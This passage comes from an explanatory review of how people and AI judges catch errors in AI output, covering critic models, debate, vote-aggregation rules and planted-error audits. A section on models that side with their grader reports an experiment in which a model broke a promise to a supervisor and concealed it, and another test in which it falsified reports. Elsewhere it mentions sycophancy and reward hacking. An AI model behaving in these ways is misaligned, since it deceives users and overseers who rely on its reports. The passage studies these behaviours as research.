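- Problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability could block a release even if user trials looked good.
- Testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who had agreed to give direct feedback.

OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop using the thumbs data. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide, since bad advice may eventually disappoint people, but it still measures how much users like the answers, so it misses errors they never discover.

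OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test isolating the effect of the thumbs data, so we can't say how much of the sycophancy that data caused. The company also gave no figures for wrong answers. X's AI note writer has a similar incentive to please its raters, although they come from opposing camps and aren't rating replies to their own messages.

### Models that side with their grader

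The model in the selection example doesn't need to know anything about the raters. A capable model might also learn that it is being graded, form beliefs about what the grader rewards, and act on those beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that tested for this behaviour.

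A model that optimizes for its grader's approval behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to teach the model that its grader rewarded different behaviour from what its developers wanted. They took versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse.

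In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a programming task it could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believed that the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

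The belief about the grader made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points late. In one run, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke the promise without telling the user. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

The later version might simply have remembered documents better. To test this, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless programming-style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and set different authorities against each other. Over four stages of training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices changed much less when two of the others conflicted, though better memory alone would presumably have had a stronger effect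 there too.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may have changed the models in other ways, and these versions lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models.

Højmark and colleagues measured whose wishes the model followed, not whether anyone believed a false statement. No human rater took part, and the grader in the documents was an automated program. Following a grader's wishes could lead a model to mislead people if the grader were a hurried person, or a reward model that imitates one. A model that sought that person's approval, and had learned which errors such people miss, would have an incentive to make its errors hard to find. The experiment didn't test this.

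### Whether people check without being told to

Wen and colleagues paid their raters to find errors. Most people who read AI output have no such incentive, and two studies published in 2026 examined what these readers do. Neither study had ground truth, so neither could measure how many errors people missed.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, conducted for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-information campaigns. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. Many checked because they had seen AI make mistakes before, or because an error at work would embarrass them. Those who didn't check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the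 AI, or that checking defeated the purpose, as one wrote: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

Respondents probably check less than these figures suggest, since people like to describe themselves as careful. "Checking" also covered anything from opening a source to reading the answer over for tone. Only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source, though more may do so and not have thought to mention it.

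About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. It is especially poorly suited to fluent errors because it directs people's effort to mistakes they have already partly noticed.

In the second study, *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) followed 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney through a semester. The students kept journals of their work with AI and judged the accuracy of each output. They rated 82.2% of 962 outputs "perfect", 17.3% as having minor flaws, and only five (0.5%) as having major hallucinations.

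The outputs may have been that good. Much of the coursework involved planning and design, where there is less to get wrong than in a list of facts. But students had a reason to be generous, because the journal required them to describe what they had done about the problem if they chose any rating other than "perfect". Only 25 of the 145 students used both "perfect" and "minor flaws" during the semester. Some of the others may have submitted very few outputs, but many students seem to have given the same rating out of habit.

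When students did step in, it was mostly because the output didn't suit the task. Shakiba and Chaffey classified 172 interventions, of which 74.4% concerned this kind of problem, such as output that was too generic or too complicated. Only 16.9% concerned something the student thought was incorrect. Students brought in outside evidence, such as a document or a reference, in just eight cases. They could judge whether an output suited their project from what they already knew, but finding a factual error would often have meant looking something up.

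The journals contain the prompts and the AI's responses, so experts could still mark a random sample of the 790 outputs that students called perfect and find out how often that rating was wrong. At 25 minutes each, roughly what Kabir and colleagues needed for a ChatGPT answer, 100 outputs would take about 42 hours. To get the false approval rate, the experts would also have to mark a sample of the outputs that students had criticised.

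## Critic models and debate: helping non-experts judge

A rater looking for an error in a long answer doesn't know where to start. A critic model makes the search much shorter by picking out a sentence and giving a reason to doubt it, so the rater only has to decide whether the objection is right. If an answer makes 40 factual claims and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than three hours, which hardly anyone would do. If a critic objects to three of them, the rater can check those in 15 minutes.

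This works only if the false claim is among the three. The rater also has to check the objection rather than trust it, because critic models make fluent errors too.

Many raters may also rely on the same critic, so they will tend to miss whatever it misses. Suppose a critic points out 70% of errors, raters always confirm these, and each rater has a 27% chance of finding each remaining error without help. A single rater then catches 78% of all errors. A majority vote of 11 independent raters catches only about 71%, because most of them will overlook the errors the critic didn't mention.

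### Early critics

OpenAI ran two early tests. The first, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), asked paid labellers to list everything wrong with short summaries. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, with a flaw the writer had tried to hide. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when a model suggested up to eight criticisms. The suggestions made little difference to how long they took.

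To check whether labellers were simply accepting bad suggestions, the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged the criticisms that labellers submitted. They considered 71% valid when labellers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the others. But even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one, so the researchers could check whether reviewers found them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the programs. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each and could run the code, but CriticGPT still caught many more of the bugs. More time alone would probably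 not have been enough. McAleese and colleagues noticed that the contractors wrote shorter reviews than CriticGPT did and sometimes didn't know the Python libraries involved.

CriticGPT also invented bugs, much more often than people did. A longer list of objections is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews often deleted its comments and less often added their own. On bugs from ordinary ChatGPT output, these teams of contractors and CriticGPT wrote reviews about as complete as CriticGPT's and much more complete than those of people working alone. The teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than people alone.

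The contractors seem to have helped mostly by removing false objections. This is encouraging for non-experts, since someone who couldn't have found a bug may still recognize that a reported bug isn't there.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. Contractors who read its criticisms agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a serious problem. A second contractor who saw no criticism rated "flawless" answers as having a serious problem only 6% of the time. This comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some contractors may also have believed persuasive criticisms that were wrong.

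### Ruling on one claim at a time

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) goes further and proposes comparing AI models on mathematics too difficult for people to mark by having people judge objections instead of whole answers. An answer counts as correct if no rival model can demonstrate a specific error in it. Each objection must come with evidence that a judge can check from a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow. For example, a judge might check whether the number 7 contradicts the claim in line 12 of a long proof, without having to decide whether the whole proof is right.

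The procedure has five steps:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The question survives only if no other model makes a successful objection to either.
2. A second model answers the question.
3. The first model accepts this answer or objects to it, with evidence.
4. The two models argue about the objection for up to five turns each.
5. A panel of other models rules on the objection, and a person decides if the panel isn't unanimous.

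A model can also challenge an answer for leaving out steps the judge needs to check it. If the challenge succeeds, the answer loses even if its conclusion is right. This rule holds authors responsible for making their work checkable, much as Wiki Education does by asking students to quote the source behind each claim.

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics. Human judges spent about 90 hours on the disputed objections. The ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their scores in three mathematics competitions. The researchers then had each model replace the human judges. The rankings hardly changed (correlations of 0.98 or more), even when the judge was GPT-3.5, which was by far the weakest of the eight at mathematics.

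As on Chatbot Arena, a ranking can be roughly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong. Marro and colleagues also used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for ground truth. The eight models' answers were right 16% to 99% of the time, but their judgments about errors agreed with GPT-5.4's 88% to 96% of the time. If GPT-5.4 was right, even models that were bad at solving the problems were fairly good at judging objections.

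The other check was for contradictions among the surviving answers. In 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, or about 4%, the two were incompatible, so at least one must have been wrong. For pairs that included GPT-3.5, the rate was 14% to 18%. This check misses any error that both models made.

The test doesn't show that lay people could do this job. The only weak judges were other models, and the human judges all had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including AI.

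Mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim and the judge can check it immediately. A false date in a history article may not contradict anything else in the text, so a critic would have to supply a source and the judge would have to read the relevant passage. This would still take much less time than checking every date in the article.

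### Debate and consultancy

A critic working alone has no opponent to point out when its objection is wrong. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know much less than either system chooses between the answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer. Researchers usually assign it the right answer half of the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary rating because the judge gets one persuasive case and no help in finding its weak points. But it is a harsher test, because a good chatbot is right much more than half of the time and isn't told to defend wrong answers.

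*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the main results from 2023 and 2024 and concludes that they depended on what the judge could see. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about a passage that the debaters could quote but the judge couldn't read, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI judges on tasks that included mathematics and coding, and found smaller gains. Much of the early benefit therefore probably came from debaters finding the right passage for judges who couldn't read it themselves. This could still help raters, who often lack the source too. However, debaters in such experiments could mark quotations as verified. Without that check, a debater could invent evidence,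 as the model trained by Wen and colleagues did.

### A debate experiment without hidden information

In October 2026, a much larger group of people judged debates in which neither side had secret information. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited about 690 people online for five versions of the experiment. They analysed the answers of 507, after excluding the rest for reasons such as failing an attention check. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on 10 technical topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers told the judges not to look anything up.

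Each judge first answered a general question, such as whether people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers aimed for roughly equal numbers of judges with right and wrong general beliefs. Judges then chose between two more specific statements, read the debate and chose again.

In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. The debater on the false side argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Its opponent cited Concorde, a supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to guess which debater was making things up, although a quick search would have settled it.

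| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

Debate helped. Of the 54 judges who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. If the debate had merely confused judges into guessing again, the two groups would have switched at about the same rate.

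But 57.6% isn't much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and 92 people who all guessed would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The false statements had misled most of the judges at first, so more than half of the 16-point gain only brought them up to the level of guessing.

Consultancy made judges 16 points more confident but no more accurate. Ordinary rating may have the same problem, because raters also see one persuasive answer and have nobody to challenge it.

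The experiment shows less clearly how much better debate is than consultancy. The final scores differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15. The changes in accuracy differ by 19 points, with a margin of about 17, but the debate group happened to start lower and so had more room to improve.

Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. They may have learned something about the topic as a whole from the debate, but confirming this would require a larger sample.

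Carro and colleagues took the true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones themselves. They didn't have subject experts check either, so a few of the "right" answers may be debatable. The ban on looking things up was a sensible way to isolate the effect of debate. But it means the experiment didn't test how well judges would do if they used the debate to decide what to look up, which is how a critic saves a rater time.

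### Judges who start with the wrong belief

After debate, accuracy rose more among judges with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, though this was still worse than guessing. Among judges with the right general belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had earlier compared debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people hold much stronger opinions. Their judges were 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. The AI model, GPT-4o, could cite reference sources, and judges could ask it questions. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles.

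| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics by about the same amount. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, but sceptics improved with it, and the difference between debate and consultancy among sceptics could be due to chance. Sceptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges, perhaps because many claims were about details that a person's general attitude doesn't settle, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, each false statement fitted a false general belief, so judges who held that belief were at a greater disadvantage.

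We calculated from the consultancy sessions, in which a single AI consultant argued for one answer, that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. This 63% false approval rate is close to what Wen and colleagues found for raters reading their trained models' arguments about passages. In 71 of the 140 sessions where the judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge gave up the right answer.

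Even with debate, judges of both kinds were right only 70.1% of the time. They did better than Carro and colleagues' judges, perhaps because the debaters had sources or because people knew more about COVID-19 than about mirror-image molecules. Rahman and colleagues held 448 sessions of each kind, but each judge took part in several, so the evidence is weaker than if 448 different people had taken part.

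### When AI models are the judges

AI companies increasingly use models instead of people to rate answers during training. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate would make these ratings more accurate. A strong model answered a question and defended its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The consultancy version had no critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, for which they had ground truth.

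The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, a score that gives equal importance to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 points. False approvals are the more important error to reduce, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while failing to reward a right one only slows learning.

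In the successful pairings, unlike the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from the successful pairings, they found that judges had done their own checking 78% to 100% of the time.

In the other two pairings, judges checked less when a critic was present. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, checked for itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed consultancy verdicts but only 16% to 31% of the debate verdicts. A human rater could easily develop the same habit and rely on the critic's opinion instead of checking. With only five pairings, though, we can't tell whether the judge's checking or the critic's greater skill mattered more.

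Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap either. If this also holds for people, a rater may need to read only one good independent critique rather than a long debate.

Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges on their technical statements. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models could already get most of the answers right, so they had less room to improve than people did. Three small open models also tended to favour whichever argument came first.

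More accurate ratings don't guarantee a better model, and Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model. But Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which training with debate led to less reward hacking (gaming the reward) than a standard method based on AI feedback.

### Panels of judges

Human judges did best when the researchers combined their votes. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then calculated what each group would have decided. The members never met as a group. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

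The researchers weighted each judge's vote by the confidence that judge had reported, from 0 to 100. If two judges choose one statement with confidence of 40 and 45, and the third chooses the other with confidence of 90, the third judge's choice wins by 90 to 85. Weighting helps if confident judges are right more often, as they were after the debate. In a pooled sample from two of the experiments, 61% of all judges were right, compared with 74% of those who reported confidence of at least 75.

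Weighting added very little, since 47 of the 72 groups were right with it and 45 without it. Voting helped about as much as the jury theorem predicts. Across the three experiments that supplied these judges, about 59% of people were right after the debate, and a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time.

Confidence would be a much worse guide after consultancy, which made people more confident without making them more accurate. Discussion had a similar effect. In one version of the experiment, small groups of judges discussed the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed the debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

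During training, debaters might learn to exploit a judge's systematic mistakes. Voudouris and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, suggest diverse juries as a possible remedy.

Carro and colleagues tested how diversity affects panels of AI judges. The uniform panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some told to hold the right general belief and others the wrong one. After reading a debate, the judges discussed it. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority.

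Being right didn't protect a minority. In these uniform panels, judges in a correct minority gave way more often than those in a mistaken one:

| Share of minority judges who changed their answer | Correct minority | Mistaken minority |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

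This difference was not statistically significant in direct tests within uniform panels, so it may be due to chance. The evidence that mixing models changes the pattern is stronger, at least for panels of seven. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the uniform ones got slightly worse. Forcing a uniform panel of three to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

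The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personas, with details such as religion and political party, so we can't tell whether the models or the personas made the difference. We also don't know whether human panels would behave the same way. Researchers could find out by having people judge practice debates, then comparing panels whose members had made the same mistakes with panels whose members had made different ones.

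## Aggregation rules and planted errors: correcting a mistaken majority

When a fluent error fools most raters, a majority vote approves it, and the jury theorem implies that a bigger crowd makes this more likely. Statisticians have devised rules that can overrule a majority, either by giving some raters more weight or by asking raters for more than a vote. These rules can work only if some raters noticed the error and something in the data sets those raters apart. For fluent errors, votes alone usually don't identify them. Including some items whose correct answers are already known helps much more.

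### Learning who is reliable from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when nobody knows the true answers. Their example was medical records, but the method suits any crowd whose members judge many of the same items.

Each rater has an error table. If the only verdicts are "right" and "wrong", the table needs just two numbers: how often the rater approves right items and how often the rater rejects wrong ones. If we knew every table, and the share $d$ of items that are wrong, we could work out how likely any item is to be wrong from its votes:

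$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{votes}) \propto d \prod_m P(\text{vote of rater } m \mid \text{wrong})$$

The same formula with $1-d$ gives the case for "right". If we knew which items were wrong, on the other hand, we could fill in the tables by counting. We know neither, so the method alternates between the two:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Count each rater's mistakes against that guess to fill in the tables.
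3. Use the tables to recalculate how likely each item is to be wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Weighting raters by how much they agree with others works well when careless raters make scattered mistakes. Careful raters then agree with one another more than careless ones do, so their votes gain weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that with two options and independent raters, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. One rater who is right 90% of the time (weight 2.20) therefore outvotes five who are right 60% of the time (0.41 each).

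When raters share mistakes, the method works against the best rater. Suppose four lay raters and one expert judge 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 20 are plainly wrong and 20 contain fluent errors. The expert judges all 100 correctly. All four lay raters approve the 20 answers with fluent errors but judge the other 80 correctly.

| | Actual rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters approve right answers | 100% | 100% |
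| Lay raters reject wrong answers | 50% | 100% |
| Expert approves right answers | 100% | 75% |
| Expert rejects wrong answers | 100% | 100% |

The first guess counts the fluent errors as right answers, so the expert seems to have rejected 20 of 80 right answers, while the lay raters look perfect. Repeating the steps doesn't change this. The problem comes from the assumption, stated in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), that raters' responses are independent given the true answer. If that were so, four raters who each missed half of 40 wrong answers would almost never miss the same 20. A single rater making 20 mistakes would be far more likely, so the method attributes the mistakes to the expert.

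*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tried the method on its nine AI judges. On 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, the method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On three other sets of questions, it gained at most 0.8 points. Weighting the votes differently can't be expected to help with 51 of the 1,000 questions, because none of the nine judges answered them correctly.

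The method might do better with people. In the same study, human panels seemed to have about twice as many independent votes as the AI panel. But the "correct" answer to these questions was whatever most of 100 people had said, so any mistake that most people shared counted as correct. That makes people look more independent than they are and hides the shared mistakes that matter here.

### Choosing the answer that beats its prediction

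In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask raters both to vote and to predict how others will vote. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than raters predicted. Suppose 65% of raters approve an answer and 35% mark it wrong, but on average raters predicted a split of 80% to 20%. "Wrong" got more votes than predicted, so the rule picks it and overturns the majority.

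The original example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who say no mostly know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also know that many others will get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict more yes votes than there actually are. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help with this question, because the two groups were about equally confident.

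So the rule works only if the informed minority expects other people to be fooled. In the 65% example, the average prediction of 80% could come from approvers who expect 87% approval and rejecters who expect 67%. If the rejecters assumed that most people would spot the error, and predicted only 20% approval, the average would drop to about 64%. Actual approval would then be higher than predicted, so the rule would select "right" and leave the fluent error uncorrected.

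This condition is plausible for some fluent errors, because someone who opened a source and found that it didn't support the text probably realises that few others checked it. But if nobody checks, there is no informed minority to find.

The rule can also overturn a majority that is right. For example, 85% of raters might approve a true statement about vaccines and predict 95% approval. The other 15% reject it, but they think most people are gullible and predict 80% approval. Actual approval is then below the average prediction of about 93%, so "wrong" is surprisingly popular. The rule can't distinguish a mistaken minority that knows it is a minority from an informed one. The proof that the rule works excludes this case by assuming ideal respondents who start from the same background beliefs and reason correctly from what they know.

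Prelec and colleagues point out that raters can also manipulate the rule, helping a favoured answer by predicting fewer votes for it than they really expect. They suggest paying raters according to a scoring formula that rewards honesty. *Information Elicitation Meets Clustering* (2021) describes the rule as more robust than picking the most common answer, but shows that strategic answers can still make it fail.

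Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and artwork prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall and 48% fewer on state capitals. Most unfamiliar artworks are cheap, so people rarely guess that one is expensive. An average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The rule helped by in effect lowering the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

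On general knowledge it made only 14% fewer errors. The general-knowledge study was the only one that used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. For 81% of its questions, the average predicted split was between 40% and 60%. People who find the second question hard tend to answer "half and half", which moves the result closer to the majority vote. This is a concern for rating AI text because many paid raters would probably do the same.

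Later tests used forecasts, with weaker results. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* covered the 256 American football games of the 2017 season, using people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. According to Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, the rule beat many media pundits there but did worse than a majority vote of the same people. Rutchick and colleagues then ran three studies of their own:

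| Share of correct forecasts | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| The same games, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| The same races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| The same races, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

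The differences are small, with a gain of two and a half games among quiz-tested football experts. Forecasts are also a poor match for fluent errors, because nobody can look up next week's score. The more useful finding is that the rule did slightly better than a majority vote among people who had shown they knew the subject, but worse among people who only claimed to.

Nobody seems to have tested the rule with human raters and AI-written text. The closest work is by Ai and colleagues, whose raters are AI models and whose data include UltraFeedback, a collection used for training models on preferences. They infer the predicted votes from how often the models agree, instead of asking for them, and prove that in their setting the rule is on average no better than majority vote. They attribute this to AI models having fewer of the systematic biases that the rule corrects. However, their main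 proof assumes that the models are no worse than guessing and err independently, which largely rules out the cases the rule is meant for, where most raters are fooled. A test with people would need only a set of AI answers that experts had already marked and one extra question per item.

### Planting known errors

With planted errors, the right answers are known in advance. Someone inserts mistakes into good text, mixes that text with the ordinary work and counts how many of the mistakes reviewers catch. If they catch 35 of 50, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. If they catch 140 of 200, the rate is the same, but the larger sample narrows the interval to about 63% to 76%.

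We can also use the rate to estimate how many real errors remain. If the same reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and found 21 real ones, the text had about 30 real errors and about nine remain. Some items should contain no errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted mistake.

Medical journals tested reviewers with planted errors long before chatbots. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, who added eight errors to a paper and found that no reviewer spotted more than five. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts a later test at the *BMJ*, in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers. More than 400 reviewers read each paper, and they found about three of the nine errors on average. These reviewers were experts asked to look for faults, so a casual voter would presumably find fewer.

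*To Err Is Human* (2025) tests an AI checker in the same way. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them. It also caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If the planted mistakes were as hard to find as the real ones, the 60 papers had about 440 mistakes, or about seven each, and the checker missed about 175.

A detection rate measured with planted errors depends heavily on which errors someone chose to plant. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of clumsy errors and 30% of fluent ones, and a company tests them with clumsy ones. If they then find nine real errors in a batch of polished AI text, the company would estimate that there were ten and that one is left. But if the real errors were all fluent, there were about 30, and 21 are left. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors by severity and found that nearly every AI system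 caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones.

The best source of realistic errors is probably mistakes that AI models made and experts found, such as the unsupported sentences that Wiki Education's staff collected. If people or models have to invent the errors, the organisers could first test them on separate readers and keep those that are about as hard to find as real ones. They should also plant errors only in drafts or private copies, because errors on a live site would mislead its readers.

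Known answers can also let the expert in the earlier example overrule the majority. Suppose the site plants some fluent errors, adds some answers it knows are right, and fills in the error tables from these items only. The lay raters approve both kinds, so their approval carries no information about whether an answer contains a fluent error. The expert approves the right answers and rejects the errors, so the expert's vote now decides. The site should keep the fluent errors separate, because the lay raters would look reliable again if it mixed in many plain errors.

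Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend a similar approach for AI judges, using a small trusted set to measure shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. When they tested the procedure on eight outside collections of factual claims, it chose plain majority voting every time. A site can use known answers to discover that its raters are fooled, but if none of them noticed the error, it needs better raters or easier checking.

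### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Planting errors takes work, and there is a cheaper method that needs only two reviewers who search the same text separately. Say that one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors on the first reviewer's list. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, then 15 is half of the total, so there are 30:

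$$\hat{N} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together they found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so an estimated five remain. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many bugs remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

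The method assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first reviewer found it. Fluent errors break this assumption. Suppose the text also contains 20 fluent errors that neither reviewer can see. The reviewers' lists and the estimate of 30 stay the same, but the text now contains 50 errors, and 25 remain unfound instead of five.

This can happen even if the reviewers catch some of the fluent errors. If a text has 20 plain errors that each reviewer finds 90% of the time and 30 fluent ones that each finds 10% of the time, each list will have about 21 errors, with 16 or 17 in common. The formula then gives an estimate of about 27 errors in total. The reviewers have found 25 or 26 between them, so they would think they had almost finished when about half of the errors were still in the text.

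False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If five of the second reviewer's 15 "errors" were not errors, and the first reviewer didn't list them, the corrected estimate is 20 × 10 / 10 = 20 errors, all of which the reviewers have already found. This matters when one reviewer is a critic model, since CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Someone has to confirm the errors on both lists before using the formula.

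Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93, so combining different systems helped a lot. But the seven errors that every system missed suggest a shared blind spot, because all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An overlap estimate can't count a kind of error that never appears on any list, so Litvak knew about these seven only because he had planted them.

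A site could therefore use planted errors to check its overlap estimates. It could also pair a reviewer who looks for faulty reasoning with one who checks the sources, so that they are less likely to miss the same errors.

### When raters ask an AI

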